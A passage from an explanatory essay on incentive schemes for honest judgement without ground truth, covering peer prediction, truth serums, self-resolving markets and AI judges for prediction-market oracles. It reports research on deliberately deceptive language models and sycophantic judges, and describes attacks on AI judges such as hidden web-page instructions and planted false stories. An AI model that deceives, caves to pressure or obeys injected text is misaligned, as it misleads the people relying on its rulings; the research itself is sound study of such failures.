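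The physician's approval isn't independent if the physician sees the AI's decision first. The state has invited the medical board to look at how often physicians agree with the renewal system, but if physicians tend to accept its suggestions, agreement would be high whether or not the suggestions were right. As in an endpoint committee, some physicians should decide what they would prescribe before they see the AI's choice. Even then, the physician and the AI may rely on the same answers from the patient, so if the questionnaire leaves out something important, both can make the same mistake. The state may learn of it only by asking patients later how they are.

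## Paying for honest judgements when no answer is ever revealed

Reviewers on a flat fee earn the same whether they read a case closely or approve it with little scrutiny. An employer can reward careful reviewers if the right answer eventually becomes known, but for many judgements it never does. Paying reviewers for agreeing with the majority, as UMA does, encourages them to guess what the others will say. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that also compare each report with other people's, but are designed to make an honest report pay better than a guess at the popular one.

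### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, gave the method its name. In their example, half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85% of the people who try it and a bad one pleases 45%, so 65% are pleased overall. If a rater is disappointed, the product is more likely to be bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will be pleased. If she earned a dollar for matching the next rater, she would claim to be pleased too.

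Under peer prediction, the rater only states her opinion, and the organiser turns it into a forecast. "Disappointed" becomes a 54% chance that the next rater will be pleased, and "pleased" becomes a 71% chance. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the next rater's actual report. Her average scores are:

- if she is honest, 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
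- if she lies, 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty pays better because a logarithmic score is highest on average when a forecaster gives her real estimate, which here is 54%. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them so that they are large enough to cover the effort of rating.

The organiser has to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products each please people. The raters have to share those beliefs and expect each other to be honest. A shopping site could estimate the figures from its old ratings, but a company commissioning the first safety review of its chatbot has no old ratings to use.

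Raters as a group can also earn more by being dishonest. If every rater always says "pleased", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. No rater gains by being the only one to switch to "disappointed", because that would score ln 0.54, or −0.62.

### Answers more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without the organiser knowing any of these figures. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

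ln(x̄ₖ/ŷₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ),

where x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share this person predicted, and ŷₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 people review the chatbot report, and 30 call it unsound although the average prediction was 15%. Each of the 30 scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, on the first term despite being in the minority. Any of them who predicted that only 10% would call it unsound loses 0.15 on the second term.

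A reviewer who finds a fault has some evidence that others will find it too, so she expects her opinion to be more common than people who missed the fault expect it to be. She therefore thinks her real opinion is the one whose popularity the group is most likely to underestimate, and she expects to be paid most for stating it.

A related method uses the same idea to pick an answer when the majority is wrong. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, so the method selects it. But the method needs some people to know the answer, and a panel asked about the aether in 1880 might have had nobody who did.

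Prelec's proof assumes a very large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them rationally. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 rules of this kind and notes that public datasets often show people starting from very different beliefs. Later versions of the truth serum work with two or three people, though most improvements make the rules more complicated.

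### Agreement that chance doesn't explain

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that needs neither known odds nor predictions, because it compares reviewers across several tasks. Two reviewers each read several reports, some of them the same. Both earn 1 if they agree on a report they have both read, and both lose 1 if the first reviewer's verdict on one report matches the second's verdict on a different one. The deduction cancels the reward for agreement they could reach without reading anything.

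Suppose half of the reports are flawed and two honest reviewers are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the reports they share. Each calls half of the reports flawed, so their verdicts on two different reports match 50% of the time. Their average payment is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. If both always say "fine", their verdicts always match, whether the reports are shared or different, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

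Shnayder and colleagues extended the rule in 2016 to questions with more than two answers. Reviewers don't need to know how many reports are flawed, but the reports have to be similar enough that how often reviewers' answers match on different reports is a fair estimate of how often they would match by chance on the same one.

When half of the reports are flawed, reviewers who are right with probability p earn 2(p − ½)² on average. They earn 0.18 at 80% accuracy and 0.32 at 90%. But reviewers who are right only 20% of the time also earn 0.18, so on a hard-to-supervise task, reviewers can earn well by making the same mistakes as each other.

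### A signal cheaper than reading

Reviewers can also agree about something irrelevant. Suppose half of the reports have polished prose, which is obvious at a glance and has nothing to do with whether they are flawed. Both reviewers call the polished reports fine and the others flawed:

| How both reviewers judge | Agreement on the same report | Agreement across different reports | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
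| They read carefully and are right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| They always say "fine" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| They look only at the prose | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Even reviewers who never made a mistake would earn only 0.50, and they would have to do the reading. If a careful reviewer is paired with one who judges by the prose, their verdicts match half the time on every report, so she earns nothing on average and would do better to stop reading.

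Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no scoring rule can remove this problem if it uses only the reviewers' reports and no advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed. When careful judgement takes effort, there are always situations in which every reviewer would be better off coordinating on something easier to observe, such as the grammar in a student's essay or the decor of a restaurant. The rule can't prevent this because both methods can produce the same pattern of verdicts.

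In their simpler alternative, a trusted evaluator judges a random share of the reports. Reviewers earn money for agreeing with the evaluator on those reports and get a flat fee for the rest. Suppose the evaluator is always right, the payment has the same form as before, and a careful reading takes effort that a reviewer values at 0.03. On a checked report, a careful reviewer earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and one who looks only at the prose earns 0. If the company checks a share p of the reports, careful reading is worth the effort when 0.30p > 0.03, so checking slightly more than one in ten reports is enough.

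Now suppose the company replaces the flat fee with the peer-comparison rule, hoping to get more out of the unchecked reports. Looking at the prose then earns 0.50 on each of them. For careful reading to be the better-paid strategy for the group, the company needs

0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.50(1 − p),

which means checking more than 56% of the reports. Peer comparison has made the reviewers harder to motivate. Gao and colleagues proved, under fairly mild conditions, that none of the rules they knew of that need no advance knowledge could get by with fewer checks than the flat fee.

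They assumed that rewards cost the organiser nothing, which is true of grades and website points but not of cash. They also report that a flat-fee grading system worked well over three years in a large university class. In Lehmann's example for research, people will predict honestly whether each of ten studies would replicate if there is some chance that somebody will repeat one of the studies and pay them according to the result.

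The company would still need an evaluator who could spot the unrealistic test questions, or the checks would train the reviewers to accept them.

### Tests on people

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these rules for science, policy or business. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, people recruited online played a very simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and could see the possible earnings. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. But the game made collusion easy. Honesty also took no effort, so flat pay might do worse when finding the answer takes a day's reading.

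Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum don't explain the rule. Instead, researchers tell people they will earn the most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it often works. In 2013, Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. People who knew the question was hypothetical said 77%, people who had heard the claim about truthfulness said 47%, and people who had to pay gave 44%. The effect was weaker in a 2010 study by Barrage and Lee, where 81% said they would vote for a donation, 66% said so after hearing the claim, and 40% voted for it when the money was real.

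These experiments show that people respond to the claim that honest answers earn the most. They would probably have given the same answers if the researchers had paid them at random. The claim is true only if the other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is better evidence for the rule itself. The participants heard no such claim and only saw their scores after each question. As the survey went on, they said they recognised fewer of the names that the researchers had made up.

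Lehmann blames the thin evidence mainly on complexity, because a payment rule can't motivate people who don't understand how their answers affect their pay. But better understanding could also backfire, because professional reviewers with thousands of dollars at stake would study the rule closely, and some would notice that they can earn well by judging the work on its prose.

Secrecy matters as well. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes peer prediction as the classic way to get honest opinions on subjective questions, such as whether Zelensky wore a suit. But it notes that the method's guarantees assume people report at the same time without talking to each other. UMA's voters don't meet that condition, because they discuss disputes on Discord before they vote.

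### Forecasts that settle on later forecasts

The answers to some questions come too late to be used for paying forecasters, or depend on a policy that no government adopts. In 2021, Karger and colleagues tested a way to pay for forecasts on such questions. They randomly assigned 1,284 online recruits to one of three payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. One group received a flat fee, another was paid for accuracy once the outcomes were known, and the third was paid for predicting what a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, would say. The third group was significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group and about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy.

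The result is promising, but Lehmann notes that the recruits may have treated the superforecasters' opinion as a close stand-in for the truth. In the full method, reciprocal scoring, two similar groups predict each other's forecasts, and people may have less reason to share what they know when the other group is no better informed. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of COVID-19 deaths under different policies. The teams gave similar answers, but nobody could check whether they were right.

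Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no oracle to announce an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. At 5%, for example, it would last for 20 forecasts on average. The final forecast then stands in for the outcome. If r is that forecast, q is someone's own and q₀ is the one just before it, that person earns

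r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd that never changes the opening forecast makes no money.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead. Otherwise, someone near the end could try to mislead the final forecaster, who reads every earlier forecast, by exaggerating. Earlier forecasters have less influence on the final one because several people with their own information forecast in between. Since the closing time is random, nobody can count on being among the last few.

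Honest forecasting is an equilibrium in this market if enough informed people take part and they are rational, share the same starting beliefs and have independent evidence. Independence is doubtful in the chatbot's case, because forecasters who all read the same safety report would all lack the information it omits. If none of them noticed the missing heart-attack patients, the market could close at a 95% chance that the chatbot is safe. Everyone who had pushed the forecast up would make a profit and keep it whatever happened later.

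### Scoring language models by their peers

A language model doesn't have to understand a payment rule to respond to it, because training adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore used peer prediction to evaluate and train models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is, then estimates it again after reading model A's answer. Model A's score is

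ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If reading A's answer doubles the expert's estimated probability of B's answer, A scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The models take turns in each role. Miller and colleagues' method requires an organiser to know the probabilities in advance, but here the expert supplies them, and it can do so without the right answer.

In slides for a talk on this work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The right answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that other people will say 3, but people who say 3 have no reason to expect anyone to say 4. Better-informed answers should therefore be more useful for predicting other people's answers.

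Qiu and colleagues ran their experiments on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. To make training data, they had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B write answers, one under instructions to deceive, and had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score them. They had also trained a version of Llama to deceive, and retraining it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. Retraining on grades from an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even though the judge had 7 billion parameters.

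The most surprising result is that peer prediction still worked across a size gap of more than a hundredfold, whereas ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears an informant. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony more than a capable one, who can work out most of the case alone. An honest informant therefore helps a weak juror a lot and a liar does a lot of damage, which makes the two informants' scores easier to tell apart.

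A stronger expert can make the scores worse. In one test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores tracked whether individual answers were correct, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The pattern is less consistent in another test, which paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. Depending on the models, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, and one of the best results came from an expert larger than the models it scored. A developer would have to try several experts on questions with known answers before trusting one on questions without them. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and size is only a rough measure of ability.

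Deceptive participants can outscore honest ones if there are enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored higher once two of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. To check that the method wasn't simply rewarding similar answers, Qiu and colleagues used participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and again found that weaker experts did better. Models from different developers can still share mistakes, and if they agree on a wrong answer, they could all score highly.

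The method also works best on subjects where answers are easiest to check. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences. Even the humanities questions had answer keys, so they were more clear-cut than the question of whether a chatbot is safe enough to release.

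Another difficulty in the slides is that a model has no incentive to report information that only it has, because that information doesn't help to predict anyone else's answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with the information, but they call this a heuristic and aren't satisfied with it.

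## AI models as judges

Peer prediction needs several participants and a payment rule they understand. Having a language model read the evidence and give a ruling is simpler. UMA has built such a judge, called OOTruthBot, which Kota says costs about half a cent per question. Its accuracy is less certain because Kota reports about 90% in one place and about 78% in another.

### How a model settles a question

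Usually, software searches for evidence, the model reads it alongside the resolution criteria and gives an answer and a confidence level, and a person or another model takes over if the answer looks doubtful. In Kota's version, a search engine found up to ten sources per question, none published more than a day after the question's resolution date. Each model received the same sources and returned "yes" or "no", a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons.

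Careful reasoning can't make up for evidence that the search missed. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three of Kota's models answered "no" because his name was missing from lists of hosts. Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99. It did, but the sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models took the lack of any report of the rise as evidence that it hadn't happened. An AI judge of the chatbot report could make the same mistake if it saw only the report and its logs, because neither mentions the patients who describe their symptoms badly.

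Newer models do well on clear questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three agents running Gemini 3 Pro search the web and settle 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. When the three disagreed, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the rulings by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and in the other two the system should have cancelled the question because the data needed to settle it was unavailable. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

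These questions were unusually clear-cut because the researchers chose them from 14,073 drafted by AI agents, keeping only those that other agents rated as unambiguous and almost certain to be resolvable. Questions about whether a chatbot is safe enough would not have passed.

The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so escalating only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed would have taken about 28 hours, compared with about 325 hours for all 1,499. But the Gemini agents never voted to cancel a question, and they tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source. Comparing three copies of the same model can't reveal a habit that all three share.

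### Matching UMA's answers

Disputed questions are a harder test. Wen and colleagues gave five models web access and asked them to settle 259 Polymarket questions that someone had disputed. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted:

| Model | Matched UMA's answer | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen-Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
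| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 71.43% | 86.10% |

A model can agree with UMA and still be wrong, because UMA makes mistakes. A model that said "yes" to the Ukraine minerals question would have scored a point for repeating one of UMA's most criticised rulings. If UMA were right 95% of the time, a model that matched 90% of its answers could be right anywhere from 85% to 95% of the time, depending on whether it disagreed with UMA's correct answers or with its mistakes.

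The test may also have been easier than it sounds. Wen and colleagues say the models reproduced UMA's votes, but the typical history they give is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. On Polymarket, that sequence usually means that nobody challenged the second answer, so no vote decided the market. Many of the 259 disputes may therefore have concerned a premature first answer to a question that was no longer in doubt. The researchers also relied on the prompt to stop the models from using information from after UMA's decision, so a model that found a news story about the outcome could have copied the answer.

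### Three models on Kalshi's questions

Kota tested whether several models do better than one, using 1,189 questions that Kalshi had settled. The three models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its tables. All three are small or old by current standards.

| Who decided | Matched Kalshi |
|---|---|
| The best single model, DeepSeek-V3 | 82.42% |
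| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

Weighted voting beat the best single model by about 12 questions out of 1,189. Kota reports no statistical test of the difference, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The fall to 76% is not strong evidence against letting models debate, because almost none of it came from answers that changed during the debate. Kota blames the fall on confident but mistaken models talking the others out of correct answers, but by Kota's own counts, only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed after the models read each other's reasoning. Of those, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. The models must therefore have averaged about 76% before they saw any arguments, compared with 82% when the same models worked alone. Something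 else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the wording of the prompts.

The exchange still wasted computing, since the changes it caused were no better than chance. Unlike in the debates that Irving and his co-authors proposed, nobody assigned the models opposing sides, and no separate judge checked a disputed point.

Accuracy varied a lot by subject. Weighted voting was right on 93% of sports questions and 91% of election questions, but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of company questions. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a similar test of a single-model oracle, on Polymarket questions with more than $100,000 each in trading. Kota gives its accuracy as 99.7% for sports and 84.3% for politics. Heavily traded questions get more news coverage, which makes them easier to look up, and the model may have seen some of the answers in training.

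### Knowing when to ask a person

A judge that is right 83% of the time would still be useful if it could tell which of its answers to doubt. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and by whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415) |
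| Two against one | 56.52% right (46) | 58.18% right (165) |

If the system settled only the questions in the top left cell, it would handle 47% of all the questions and get about 12 wrong. People would have to settle the other 626.

Disagreement among the models is, on its own, a weaker warning of a mistake. Majority voting made 203 mistakes, and in 114 of them all three models had agreed on the wrong answer. One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts in one version of the bill at about $625 billion and said another version would cut over $200 billion more. All three models judged that the total probably passed the threshold, but they answered "no" because none of the sources stated that the bill had become law, although it had.

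A confidence rule can filter out difficult questions only if the models have low confidence on them. On a hard-to-supervise task, the models may all be confident and wrong. If all three judged fluent test questions to be natural, the chatbot report would fall in the top left cell, and no person would read it.

### Nine judges, about two opinions

By Condorcet's formula, the majority vote of Kota's three models would have been right about 91% of the time if their mistakes had been independent. It was right 83% of the time because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong.

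Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kota's three models had an average correlation of 0.60, so they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4, independent judges. Part of that correlation comes from the shared search results, and using different models would not remove that part. Letting each model do its own search might help.

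Kohli tested nine models from seven developers. Each model had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

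The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use the answer key. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective judges, when models had to pick the better of two AI answers.

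Other researchers have found much the same with different panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so taking a vote can help.

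The two papers differ on how much it helps to mix models. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added much more than a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. A company that wants several AI opinions on a safety report should therefore get them from different developers, but should not count nine approvals as nine independent pieces of evidence.

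### Grading open-ended work

Most AI judges grade essays, code, research and other models' answers, and developers usually measure them by how often they agree with people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Professional work is harder to grade. An AI grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built for GDPval agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

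An AI grader can reach such figures and still have biases that a developer could exploit. Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Stronger judges are less easily misled by such padding, but length can still affect their verdicts in subtler ways. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues told one model to answer briefly or at length. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 23% to 64%, and a statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42–52%.

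The evidence that models prefer their own work is less clear. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The researchers had too little data to draw a conclusion. A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it preferred it. This suggests that removing the author's name from a report won't help much if the judge and the agent are the same model.

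All of these tests used models that are now old, so the size of each bias has probably changed. Even so, a company can cheaply guard against these biases by using a judge from a different developer, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and checking whether scores rise with length.

Persuasion is harder to guard against, because a good judge should change its mind when given a good reason. Kota cites research that found sycophancy, a tendency to give in to social pressure, in 58% of cases across several leading models. Once a model had given in, the behaviour persisted 78.5% of the time. In Kota's own experiment, the OpenAI model made the most independent errors of the three models and lost the most from reading the others' reasoning, dropping 26 correct answers and correcting only 16 wrong ones. A developer who gets paid when the judge approves an agent's report has a strong incentive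 to make the agent persuasive, whether or not the report is sound.

### A model fixed before betting opens

One clear advantage of AI judges over UMA's voters is that they hold no bets. In January 2026, the venture capital firm a16z crypto published *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* by the political economist Andrew Hall, who advises the firm. Hall proposes that each market name its judge in advance. The market's creator would record the exact model and prompt on a blockchain, and traders could inspect both before betting. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that it only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known weaknesses.

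That may be good enough for traders, but a price that reflects the model's habits is less useful to anyone who wants to know what will happen. Hall warns that someone could plant false stories in the sources the model reads. A public model and prompt would let an attacker test different versions of a story until one worked.

In Gensyn, a fixed model gives the first answer, and token holders can overturn it only by a large majority vote. Gensyn calculates the required majority from the model's error rate, e. Let t be the share of votes needed to overturn the model, and suppose an attacker wants a false result while everyone else votes honestly.

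- The model is right with probability 1 − e. The attacker then has to overturn it, which takes a share t of the votes.
- The model is wrong with probability e. The attacker then only has to stop the others from correcting it, which takes slightly more than 1 − t.

Gensyn treats an attack as easier the fewer votes it needs, and multiplies that ease by how often the opportunity arises. This gives (1 − e)(1 − t) for the first attack and et for the second. Raising t makes the first harder and the second easier, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

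(1 − e)(1 − t) = et, which gives t = 1 − e.

Overturning a model that is wrong 5% of the time should therefore take a 95% majority. Both attacks then score 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. With a simple majority, the first would score 0.475, ten times as much. This result holds only if the model's answer doesn't depend on who has bet what. Gensyn proves that if traders can influence the first answer, no threshold does better than a simple majority, which scores 0.5.

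The higher threshold makes correct answers very hard to overturn, but it does the same for wrong ones:

| Majority needed | Votes needed to overturn a correct answer | Votes needed to protect a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 65% | just over 35% |
| 95% | 95% | just over 5% |

UMA's five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes, so at least one of them could protect a wrong answer alone. Gensyn's derivation includes this possibility but gives it little weight because the model is rarely wrong. But over 10,000 questions, a model with a 5% error rate would give about 500 wrong answers, and a large holder could look through them for the ones worth defending. A correction could also fail without any attacker if just over 5% of the votes came from people who had misread the question.

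Gensyn suggests setting the threshold separately for each question, using the model's confidence. That works only if the confidence is accurate. When Kota's models split two to one despite an average confidence above 0.91, the majority was right 57% of the time, so a threshold above 91% would have protected a wrong answer in more than four in ten cases. Gensyn also recommends checking a model's mistakes on past questions, because models tend to make predictable ones. This requires questions with known answers, which the company with the chatbot doesn't have. For questions without a definite answer, such as the one about Zelensky's suit, Gensyn doesn't say what the oracle should report.

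### GenLayer's AI juries

The blockchain GenLayer replaces the human voters as well. Its validators are participants who put up deposits and use language models to judge questions that ordinary smart contracts can't. In the procedure described in GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, the software picks a small group of validators at random and makes one the leader. The leader proposes an answer, and the others decide whether it is equivalent to an acceptable one. If most of them accept it, the answer stands unless someone appeals in time.

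Whoever appeals has to post a bond. New validators then join the original ones and vote on whether to reopen the case. If they vote to reopen it, a new leader answers the question and the whole group reviews the result. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until there is a settled majority or every validator has taken part. Successful appellants earn a reward, and unsuccessful ones lose their bond. According to the podcast Unchained, a dispute can reach 1,500 AI validators and still end within minutes, far sooner than a UMA vote.

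jmlago (2025), in *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, gives the condition for such a jury to work when some validators are hostile. Suppose a share a of them always vote for the wrong answer and each of the others is right with probability p. The correct answer gets a share (1 − a)p of the votes on average, which must be more than half, so

p > 1/(2(1 − a)).

If 10% of validators are hostile, the honest ones have to be right more than 55.6% of the time, and if 30% are hostile, more than 71.4%. If the honest validators exceed that threshold and their errors are independent, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the correct answer.

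However, jmlago defines p as the chance of voting with the eventual majority of validators, not the chance of being right. The mathematics then guarantees only that a large jury will reach the same answer as an even larger one. jmlago acknowledges this and adds that whether the answer matches reality depends on who the validators are.

The claim about independence is more misleading. According to jmlago, validators that run the same model with different random seeds cast independent votes, like repeated rolls of a loaded die. That is true for any one question, but the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. If a model always gets the same 82% of questions right and the other 18% wrong, validators running it will be right 82% of the time, whether there are five of them or 1,500.

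In tests by Wen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with UMA on 31 questions but varied its answer between runs on only 11. It therefore gave the same answer every time on at least 20 of the 31, so appealing to more copies of the same model would rarely have changed the outcome.

GenLayer can also give validators different instructions, for example by telling one to think like a sceptical lawyer and another like an investigative journalist. jmlago expects this to reduce shared bias, but the evidence from *SynthAVE* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests that varying the prompts doesn't help much. Using different models would help more, but validators lose money for voting against the majority, so their safest choice is to run the model most others run.

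Someone can also manipulate the judge through the text it reads, for example by hiding an instruction on a web page to answer "yes". GenLayer tries to prevent this by cleaning the input and randomly changing the prompt's structure and the model's settings, so that an attacker can't prepare one text that works every time. jmlago calls a guaranteed attack infeasible but reports no tests. An attacker may not need a guarantee, because a text that works on most versions of the prompt would still win most votes.

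### Betting against the judge

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) gives people a way to argue with an AI judge and makes them pay if they lose. In its example market, traders bet on which of several AI models is best at a task and submit test questions with answers as evidence. An AI judge rejects any question that is irrelevant, wrong or a repeat. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, the models' scores on them determine each model's chance of being declared the winner.

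A trader who thinks the judge was wrong to accept or reject a question can stake money to challenge the ruling. If several traders want to object, an auction selects the one willing to stake the most. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the same judge rules again after reading the counter-argument and its own earlier reasons. If the judge changes its ruling, the trader gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the trader loses the stake.

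Hossain and colleagues argue that only traders with a real objection will expect to profit, which assumes that bad arguments won't persuade the judge. Suppose a trader stakes $100 for a reward of $20, and getting a bad question accepted would also add $500 to the value of their bets. If a misleading argument has a 20% chance of persuading the judge, the trader gains 0.2 × $520 − 0.8 × $100, or $24, on average. The procedure also offers no appeal beyond the judge, so a mistake stands if no argument can change the judge's mind. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors.

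The random choice of a winner has a cost as well. With two models that answer shares θ₁ and θ₂ of the questions correctly, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and the market's creator chooses τ. At τ = 1, a model that gets 90% of the questions right beats one that gets 60% right only 57% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it wins 95% of the time, but each question then has more influence on the result, so traders have more to gain by withholding evidence that hurts their bets. Collecting more questions reduces that problem.

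For the medical chatbot, the most useful part of this design is that it pays for evidence. A nurse who had never seen the safety report could submit "bad heartburn since lunch, arm feels weird" and earn money if the chatbot failed on it and a rival didn't. Such submissions could show that one chatbot handles these messages better than another. But the market pays nothing for a message that every chatbot fails on, and the company may most need to see those messages before deciding whether its own chatbot is safe enough to release.

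## Whether checking only the checkable moves scrutiny away from what matters

Paying for one part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, as when a market pays nurses only for messages on which one chatbot beats another. If a company trains its agents on what a program can check and rates its reviewers by how many checks they finish, the agents and the reviewers may neglect the questions that no program can answer. Economists worked out when this happens long before anyone trained a language model.

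### Two tasks and ten hours

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up teaching creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested, and argued that a fixed wage would be better. A footnote mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

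In a simple version of their model, a worker spends c hours on one task and f hours on another. The employer pays a fixed sum s plus a rate for each task, so the worker earns on average

s + pc + qf.

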